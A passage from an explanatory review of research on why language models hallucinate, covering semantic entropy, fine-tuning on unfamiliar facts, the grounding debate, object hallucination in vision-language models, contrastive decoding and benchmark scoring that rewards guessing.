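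The basic finding holds in models from more than one company. Ferrando and colleagues found similar directions in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, though adding them had less effect there. But their interventions were large, about twice the size of the internal state they were changing. The changes to Claude also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. The circuit is probably real, but the account of it is incomplete, and the experiments concern names, so they provide little evidence about errors in arithmetic or in summarising a document.

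A model's internal activations can contain better information about its likely errors than its replies convey, even when it is asked directly. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Yet in an older Gemma chat model, they found a direction in the activations that was normally active on phrases such as "the cause remains under investigation". This direction predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

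### Semantic entropy

Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't inspect its internal state, but they can ask the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into an algorithm:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten, at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
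2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. A second language model makes this judgement, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

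Suppose someone asks where a minor poet was born, and the ten answers split 6, 3 and 1:

| Meaning | Answers | Share $p_c$ | $-p_c \ln p_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Hull | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| York | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy is lowest, at 0, when all ten answers agree and highest, at 2.30, when all ten differ. At 0.90, the system abstains if its designers chose a threshold below that value. Without the grouping step, ten different phrasings of "Leeds" would count as ten different answers. The example uses only counts of answers, so the method works even when a company hides its model's probabilities. The standard version also weights the answers by probability and performs about as well.

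Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and simple mathematics. Its average AUROC was 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. A detector trained on the models' internal states scored 0.687, and did worse on questions unlike those it was trained on. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it needs no training examples.

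To test longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims were more likely to be false when these answers varied, and the method again beat asking the model whether a claim was true.

The algorithm can group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a British television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the algorithm treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

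A more serious limitation is that the entropy score cannot detect an error the model makes every time. If the poet was born in Hull but the model answers "Leeds" ten times out of ten, the only share is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0, the same as for a correct answer given ten times. More samples would not help, because the method measures disagreement and the model's answers all agree. Likely sources of such errors include common misconceptions learned from the training text and repeated mistakes in reasoning.

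Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only "confabulations", by which they mean wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. Kim and colleagues use the word in a different sense, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can make a model worse at using what it learned earlier. People or other models write the example answers used in instruction tuning, and these answers may contain facts that the model being trained never learned. Several researchers suspected that imitating such answers teaches a model to state things it has no basis for.

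Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the question in their paper's title, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. They tested the copies on other questions, without any documents to consult, and used wrong answers as a proxy for hallucinations.

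The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to repeat known ones. If training stopped when performance peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple formula fitted the results well:

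$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to reproduce, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If unknown examples that the model has learned make up half of the training set, they lower accuracy by about 4 points.

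The damage was much greater when every training example was unknown. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly when it chose its most likely tokens, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question missing from the training set, so learning where a village is could affect an answer about who founded a company.

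Leaving out the unknown examples prevented most of this decline. Another remedy was to keep the questions but replace their answers with "I don't know". For a set that was half unknown, the published percentages work out as follows, per 100 test questions:

| Label on unknown examples | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
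| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, the new labels removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 correct ones. That is a good trade for most purposes, and it suggests that the model could learn which questions it was likely to get wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but later work supports their main result. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable without the new facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) also reproduces the effect and cites studies that found it in longer texts and in individual claims within instruction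 data.

Researchers explain the effect in different ways. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a general habit of answering without knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a consistent finding by Kang and co-authors: when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the responses given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. The 2026 study describes the damage as forgetting, with new facts disrupting old ones. The "I don't know" experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the new labels remove both the examples of answering without knowledge and the new facts. Both may be right, since a habit of guessing does not easily explain why a model would lose answers it used to get right every time.

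### When the model has the facts

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues described errors in which the model gave the relevant facts when asked for them separately but didn't use them. They paired scientists with similar careers and wrote a description that fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one out. In one example, they describe a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and ask whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may answer "Einstein" because its training text links him so strongly to relativity, even though the description excludes him.

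Four models answered 2,925 such questions, without web search and at two levels of reasoning effort. The researchers also asked the models about the deciding fact in a separate question for each scientist.

| Model and reasoning effort | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both separate answers were right | Share of all wrong choices made with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
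| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |

The model had answered both separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of its errors, and both incorrectly in at most 5.5%. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. Missing knowledge still mattered. Claude at high effort chose wrongly in 29% of cases where it had missed at least one of the facts, compared with 2.6% where it had both right. Some of the correct separate answers may have been lucky guesses, which would overstate the share of errors made despite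 knowing both facts. Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rate isn't fairly comparable with the others.

Another 500 questions include all the information needed to answer them. They resemble a puzzle in which a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues count these errors as hallucinations, though most people would call them mistakes in reasoning.

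The researchers argue that these errors occur because a common association from pretraining, which they call a shortcut, outweighs the evidence in the prompt. They support this with a theorem, but its main version assumes that the prompt does not change the model's relative preference between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. The data also rule out the simplest version of the idea, that models prefer famous names. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, and every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. The researchers suggest that narrower associations are responsible, such as one between a person and an award, but they could not measure how often these occur in the companies' training text. The experiment shows that models can fail to use facts they have, but it does not establish why.

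Errors of this kind are also hard to detect. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above the chance level of 0.5, because the model often gave the same wrong name with confidence. Detectors that read the model's internal state scored between 0.57 and 0.66. Only a checker with access to the scientists' profiles did well, at 0.99, but it needs a reliable outside source.

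### How much is missing knowledge?

Hu and colleagues designed the questions in the experiment with scientists to provoke such errors, so it cannot show how common they are in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues started from ordinary trivia and short factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. They reworded each question without adding hints, varied the instructions and sampling settings, and recorded whether the right answer ever appeared. In a second round, one instruction invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

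| Result over all variations | Instructions to answer only | One instruction invites "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, but expressed doubt at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Never right and never doubtful | 36% | 4% |

On these figures, missing knowledge explains at most about 38% of the errors, and testing more rewordings could only lower that share. But "right at least once" is a generous test of knowledge. For a typical question in that group, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly, and Llama 13%. Some of those correct answers may have been luck, and a fact that a model gives one time in six is of little use to someone who asks once. The models have probably only half-learned many of these facts.

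When invited to express doubt, the models showed some sign of uncertainty on almost all the questions they had never answered correctly, so they had a usable signal that the ordinary instructions did not bring out. However, a model that expressed doubt on one of many variations of a question would not necessarily abstain when a user asked the original. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the few errors that still showed no doubt. Methods that read internal states were the most promising for these errors, and methods that relied on the model's wording did worst.

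For small models answering trivia, somewhat more than a third of errors seem to come from missing knowledge, and most of the rest from knowledge that is weak or that the model fails to apply. In most cases of missing knowledge, the model fails to act on an available signal that it does not know the answer, partly because common training and testing methods reward guessing over admitting doubt. Acting on this signal more often would prevent many errors, but it would help much less with confident errors that a model repeats every time, because the available signals are weakest for those.

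## Is the cause a lack of knowledge grounded in the world?

Some researchers think language models trained only on text hallucinate because they have no contact with the world. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, write that flaws in training data turn into hallucinations because models learn "statistical correlations rather than grounded facts". Grounding means a link between words and something outside text, such as a picture or experience of the world. If a lack of grounding is the main cause, more text will not solve the problem, but training on images from cameras might.

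### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018. By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as ink on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation

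$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

which consists of pairs $(e, i)$. In each pair, $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker can use it to convey, usually about the world outside language. To understand an expression is to get from $e$ to $i$. A text corpus contains only the expressions, so in their view a model that sees nothing else can't learn the pairing.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when A describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some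 sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick. When Bender and Koller described the same emergency to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller also give two narrower examples that don't require ingenuity. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run, and is then asked for a program's output. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and is then asked to count the jumping dogs in a picture. They agree that these tests are unfair, and use them to show what the training data lacks.

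The main reply is that text reflects much of the world's structure, because people write about real things. The code on GitHub, for instance, includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should produce. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn what Java means from these tests, but they count the tests as partial grounding and add that a developer would have to equip the system to recognise them. They also warn that text records the world unevenly. For example, few people write "four-legged dog", because nearly all dogs have four legs.

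Bender and Koller respond to the objection that enough text might suffice by arguing that people constantly have new things to convey, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This is the weakest part of their case, because a system that has learned general patterns doesn't need to memorise each reply. Their treatment of translation has a different problem. They say that if a program trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on paired sentences, that might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. By that reasoning, good performance could never count against their thesis. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but that doesn't settle the matter, since post-training adds human judgements that Bender and Koller might count as more than form.

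The argument is about meaning rather than hallucination, but it suggests that if models make things up because they have no input from the world, giving them such an input should largely stop them from making things up about it, except when they misperceive it. The view that text already carries much of the world's structure predicts errors about things that text rarely covers, which fits the finding that models have trouble with facts seen only once. This view also allows for a model that receives a picture and still writes whatever words usually come next. Errors about birthdays don't help us choose between the two views, because a person with a lifetime of experience of the world doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday either, although they will usually admit it.

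### How a picture reaches a language model

Models that read images offer a better test. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) describe the usual way to build one. Developers start with a vision encoder already trained on images and a language model already trained on text. They then train the combination on captioned pictures, so that the language model can produce a caption from the encoder's output. Finally, they fine-tune it on questions and instructions about pictures.

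When someone submits a photograph with a question, the encoder turns the photograph into lists of numbers that describe its contents. A connecting module, sometimes just one layer, converts these into the kind of input the language model normally receives for words. The language model then processes the converted photograph and the question as one sequence and continues it as it would any other text.

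According to *First Logit Boosting* (2026), as a model's answer gets longer, the picture influences it less and familiar word patterns, which researchers call the language prior, influence it more. A model that has just written "a man sitting at a" is likely to write "table" next, whatever the photograph shows.

### Counting objects that are not there

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured the problem before large language models entered captioning. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object. Their metric, CHAIR, has two versions:

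$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

CHAIR counts an object as present if it is marked in the photograph or mentioned in captions that people wrote for it. In one example, a model produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The caption mentions three objects and one is absent, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3. For this single caption, $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. A second model wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone, and scored zero on both.

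CIDEr, a standard score for how closely a caption's wording matches human captions, was higher for the caption with the imaginary bench (0.87) than for the correct one (0.54). METEOR, another standard score, was slightly higher for the correct caption.

This matters because developers can train a model to maximise such a score. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models after ordinary training and after further training that rewarded a high CIDEr score:

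| Model | CIDEr, ordinary training | Captions with an absent object | CIDEr, trained for CIDEr | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |

Under ordinary training, models with higher CIDEr scores also hallucinated less. Training the models to optimize CIDEr raised the scores of all five, but three of them hallucinated more than before, and TopDown's hallucination rate rose by more than half.

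To find out where the imaginary objects came from, the researchers built two simpler predictors, one that saw only the picture and one that saw only the preceding words. The caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" included a fork that was not in the picture. The word-only predictor ranked "fork" first for the last word, while the picture-only predictor suggested a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Among versions of one captioning model, those that hallucinated more made errors more like the word-only predictor's. One model's errors resembled the word-only predictor's early in training and the picture-only predictor's later, which suggests that it learned fluent English before it learned to use the picture.

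Hallucinated objects also tended to come late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption. This fits the idea that the picture's influence fades, but LRCN, which receives the picture again at every word, hallucinated more than FC, which receives it only at the start. Supplying the picture at every word is evidently not enough to make a model use it well.

### Yes-or-no questions

By 2023 large language models were writing the captions, and some hallucinated more than the smaller systems before them. Li and colleagues found that 32.7% of short captions from LLaVA, an early open model, mentioned objects that weren't in the image, compared with about 9% to 13% for four older systems. They also found that CHAIR scores could change sharply with the wording of the request. LLaVA's figure rose to 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", largely because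 it wrote more. InstructBLIP, whose captions were about eight words long, scored below 4% on both requests.

Li and colleagues therefore designed POPE, which asks direct questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the objects are present and half are absent. The easiest version picks the absent objects at random, and a harder one picks the most common objects in the collection. The hardest picks objects that most often appear alongside those in the image, such as a fork when the image shows a plate. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. On the easiest version, the models LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl scored 54% and 53%, and both answered "yes" more than 95% of the time.

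The models tended to hallucinate objects that were common in their training data. About half of the hallucinated objects in their captions were among the ten most common kinds in COCO, which supplied much of the models' image training data. For pictures containing a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten kinds most often found with one. So some of the bias comes from which objects people photograph together, not only from text.

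Scores on POPE have since risen so high that errors in its labels matter. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck the 500 pictures. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. In one picture, a parsley garnish had been labelled as broccoli. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong, often because the original labellers had missed someone in the background. With corrected labels, many models answered more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly, and the model that had ranked first out of 17 fell to tenth.

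Models still hallucinate objects on harder tests. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tests models with questions about objects across several pictures at once. The 29 models tested averaged 36.1% accuracy, and the best two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored 64.4% and 63.1%. Both date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

### When nobody attaches a picture

Some models describe pictures they never received. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 subject areas, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent the questions, without any images, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions of the kind that benchmarks commonly use, most models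 did so 90% to 100% of the time.

Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and distinguish it from hallucination, which they define as inventing details about a real input. But a confident description of a missing X-ray has no support in the input, so it is a hallucination in the usual sense. It is also dangerous in practice, because image uploads can fail. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it tended to diagnose disease, and its answers often included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

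The researchers then ran six standard benchmarks with the pictures removed. Four leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. They also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, this model beat the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The small model's success supports the reply to Bender and Koller, because text alone contained enough structure to answer most questions about pictures, including patterns in how the test's designers had written the questions. The support is awkward, though, because the answers carried no information from the patient's X-ray. Bender and Koller had anticipated something similar when they wrote that memorised responses might earn high scores on tests that don't demand perfection.

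Models that score well without images may still use them when they have them, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They tried to isolate the use of images by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. On the remaining questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images was 15.4%, down from 61.5% on the full set. The lower figure exaggerates the model's weakness. It is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, so the deletion probably left many questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The method is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how well they use images.

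GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was left out without comment. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently when it proceeds as if a picture were present, although they did not examine its internal computation.

### Subtracting the habit

If language priors cause hallucinated objects, one remedy is to estimate what the model would write from habit and subtract it. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, did this without retraining the model. They ran it twice for each token, once with the original picture $v$ and once with a copy $v'$ blurred by random noise. With $x$ as the question and $y$ as a candidate token, the new score is

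$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid v', x)$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction and is usually 1. *MAD* (2026) explains that when the picture is degraded, a word that depends on it should lose much of its score, while a word that comes from habit should keep its score.

One of Leng and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a black banana. As they added noise, the probability of "black" fell and the model favoured "yellow" and "green". With invented scores and $\alpha = 1$, the correction works like this:

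| Word | Score, clear picture | Score, noisy picture | Corrected score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 41% | 80% |
| Yellow | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 50% | 18% |
| Green | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 9% | 2% |

Subtraction can also promote absurd words that score very badly with the noisy picture. To prevent this, the method first discards any token whose probability with the clear picture is less than a tenth of the top token's. In the banana example the cut-off is 5%, so all three colours are kept.

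On POPE, the method raised accuracy by up to 5.8 percentage points. In the published results for the hardest COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.9% because it recognised more of the objects that were present. But the share of absent objects it claimed to see also rose, from about 15% to 22%. For InstructBLIP, that share fell from about 27% to 20%.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, explained both patterns. Given a noisy picture, the model tends to answer "no" because it can't detect the object. Contrastive decoding subtracts that tendency, which pushes the final answer towards "yes". This helps when a model answers "yes" too rarely and hurts when it already answers "yes" too often. On one set of questions, the share of "yes" answers rose from 39% to 46%, closer to the correct 50%, and accuracy improved from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set,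 the share rose from 54% to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding.

The rest of the improvement came from the cut-off. Leng and colleagues compared their method with ordinary random sampling. When asked whether a picture contained a cell phone, LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The cut-off removes any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, which here means any token below 9.1%. That removes "yes", so the model always answers this question correctly. Always choosing the most likely token would give the same result without a noisy picture.

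Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the criticism to captions. They had three models describe 500 photographs and counted the captions that mentioned an absent object:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
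| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Always the most likely token | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Contrastive decoding did worse than its cut-off used alone. When the researchers replaced the subtraction with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA's figure fell to 51.4%. The method also runs the model twice for each token, and *ClearSight* (2025) reports that subtracting the language prior can make the text less coherent. These tests cover fairly small open models, but on this evidence contrastive decoding doesn't work for the reason its designers gave.

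### Having a picture and using it

Better visual input reduces hallucination. When Rohrbach and colleagues removed a captioning model's information about where objects were in the image, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 14.2% to 25.7%. To that extent the grounding explanation is right, since a model with poorer visual information relies more on patterns learned in training.

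Yet models also hallucinate when the information has reached them. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from LLaVA-1.5's internal state, whether the object named in a POPE question was in the image. The classifier could do this from the eighth of the model's 32 layers onwards, but the model's wrong "yes" had already formed by the twelfth. Contrastive decoding, which subtracts the output of a second run on a noisy image, could not fix this, partly because the noisy run still contained much of the same information about the object, so the subtraction cancelled it. Contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes".

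Errors in POPE weaken this result somewhat. The study counted 257 hallucinations among 4,500 questions about supposedly absent objects. By Neuhaus and Hein's count, about 76 of the 4,500 questions are about objects that are present, so up to 30% of the "hallucinations" could be correct answers. The study also tested only one small model. Still, most of the errors are probably real, and they resemble the cases in which language models had learned about both scientists' careers but chose the wrong name.

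It is hard to tell from one answer whether a model used the picture, because an answer based on habit can look like one based on the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares the model's responses with and without the image. Another approach is to check the input separately. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence at rates of 57% to 75%. They used CLIP to check whether the picture matched the question, and withheld the answer if it didn't. This cut the rate to 7.5%, so another program could fairly easily detect mismatches that hadn't stopped the models from answering.

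Training can make the models themselves respond when a picture is missing or mismatched. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that ordinary training data contains no such cases, so it doesn't teach a model how to handle them. The researchers added these cases and adjusted only small add-on components of the language model. Across ten base models, the share of invalid pictures that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages from blank images disappeared. Most of the remaining errors involved a real picture of the right type but the wrong subject, such as another patient's scan. The models also began to decline some questions about valid pictures.

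That experiment is the strongest evidence against treating a lack of grounded input as the whole cause. The models had a working image encoder, and most of their inventions stopped after they learned to let the picture, or its absence, change the answer. Bender and Koller could reply that real understanding also needs interaction with other people, as children have when they learn to speak, and none of these tests rules that out. But they accept that training on text with photographs can supply some grounding, which ought to be enough for naming an object in a photograph. An image-reading model that invents a fork usually needs to make better use of the picture it has. A picture would not help a text-only model asked about a birthday. That model needs either a document that contains the date or training that makes it abstain.

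## Why do training and tests reward guessing?

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues blame this scoring for much of the hallucination that survives post-training. Their theorem about pretraining explains why a model starts out making false statements, and they argue that later training doesn't remove them because developers keep the data, designs and methods that raise test scores.

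### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Under this scoring, guessing has a higher average score than abstaining on any question the model has some chance of getting right.

Taking points away for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining scores zero. An answer with probability $q$ of being right then earns, on average,

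$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or three points. (The 2025 paper prints two, but its own formula gives three.)

| Chance of being right | Average score if errors cost nothing | Average score if errors cost 3 |
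|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |

The calibrated model from the first section answered 200 questions with 90% confidence, 300 with 60% and 500 with 30%. Under ordinary scoring, it earns 510 points if it answers everything but only 180 if it abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%. If each error instead subtracts three points, it scores −960 by answering everything and 120 by abstaining below 75%.

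Several Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state how confident a model should be before answering, so that it can adjust as a student would. Without a stated threshold, either a cautious model or one that guesses more can be better, depending on the penalty for errors.

### Ten benchmarks

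Kalai and colleagues checked how ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards score "I don't know" and found that nine give it no credit. The nine include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes software bugs and each fix either passes the tests or fails.

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, the model gives a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer.

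The survey is small and dates from mid-2025. Some less prominent tests credit abstention, and AA-Omniscience, a newer benchmark, penalises errors. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine, also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong every time.

### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

In a post about the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions chosen to be hard. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first.

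For the 2026 version of the paper in Nature, they repeated the comparison and added a condition in which the prompt told the models always to guess:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

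When both models had to guess, they made almost the same number of errors. GPT-5-mini's low error rate therefore came almost entirely from abstaining rather than from greater knowledge. Abstaining lost it about 6 right answers per 100 questions and prevented 56 wrong ones. In its post, OpenAI doesn't explain how it trained the newer model to abstain.

The Nature paper also tests whether scoring can make a useful remedy look bad. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether their two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The published scores imply these results:

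| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a threshold of 50% and the scoring matched it, the check raised all four models' scores. Stating the threshold also helped without the check. GPT-5's score, counted as right answers minus wrong ones, rose from 5 to 18 per 100 questions. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

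Kalai and colleagues report that the check helps even when errors carry no penalty, as long as the model is told this in the prompt. But in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result shows only that a second attempt is useful.

The arithmetic of the scoring argument is correct, but the claim that leaderboards drive what developers build is less well supported. Companies do advertise their scores on these benchmarks, but nobody has changed the leaderboards and measured whether hallucination falls. Developers can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released a model that scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence.

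### How post-training changes confidence

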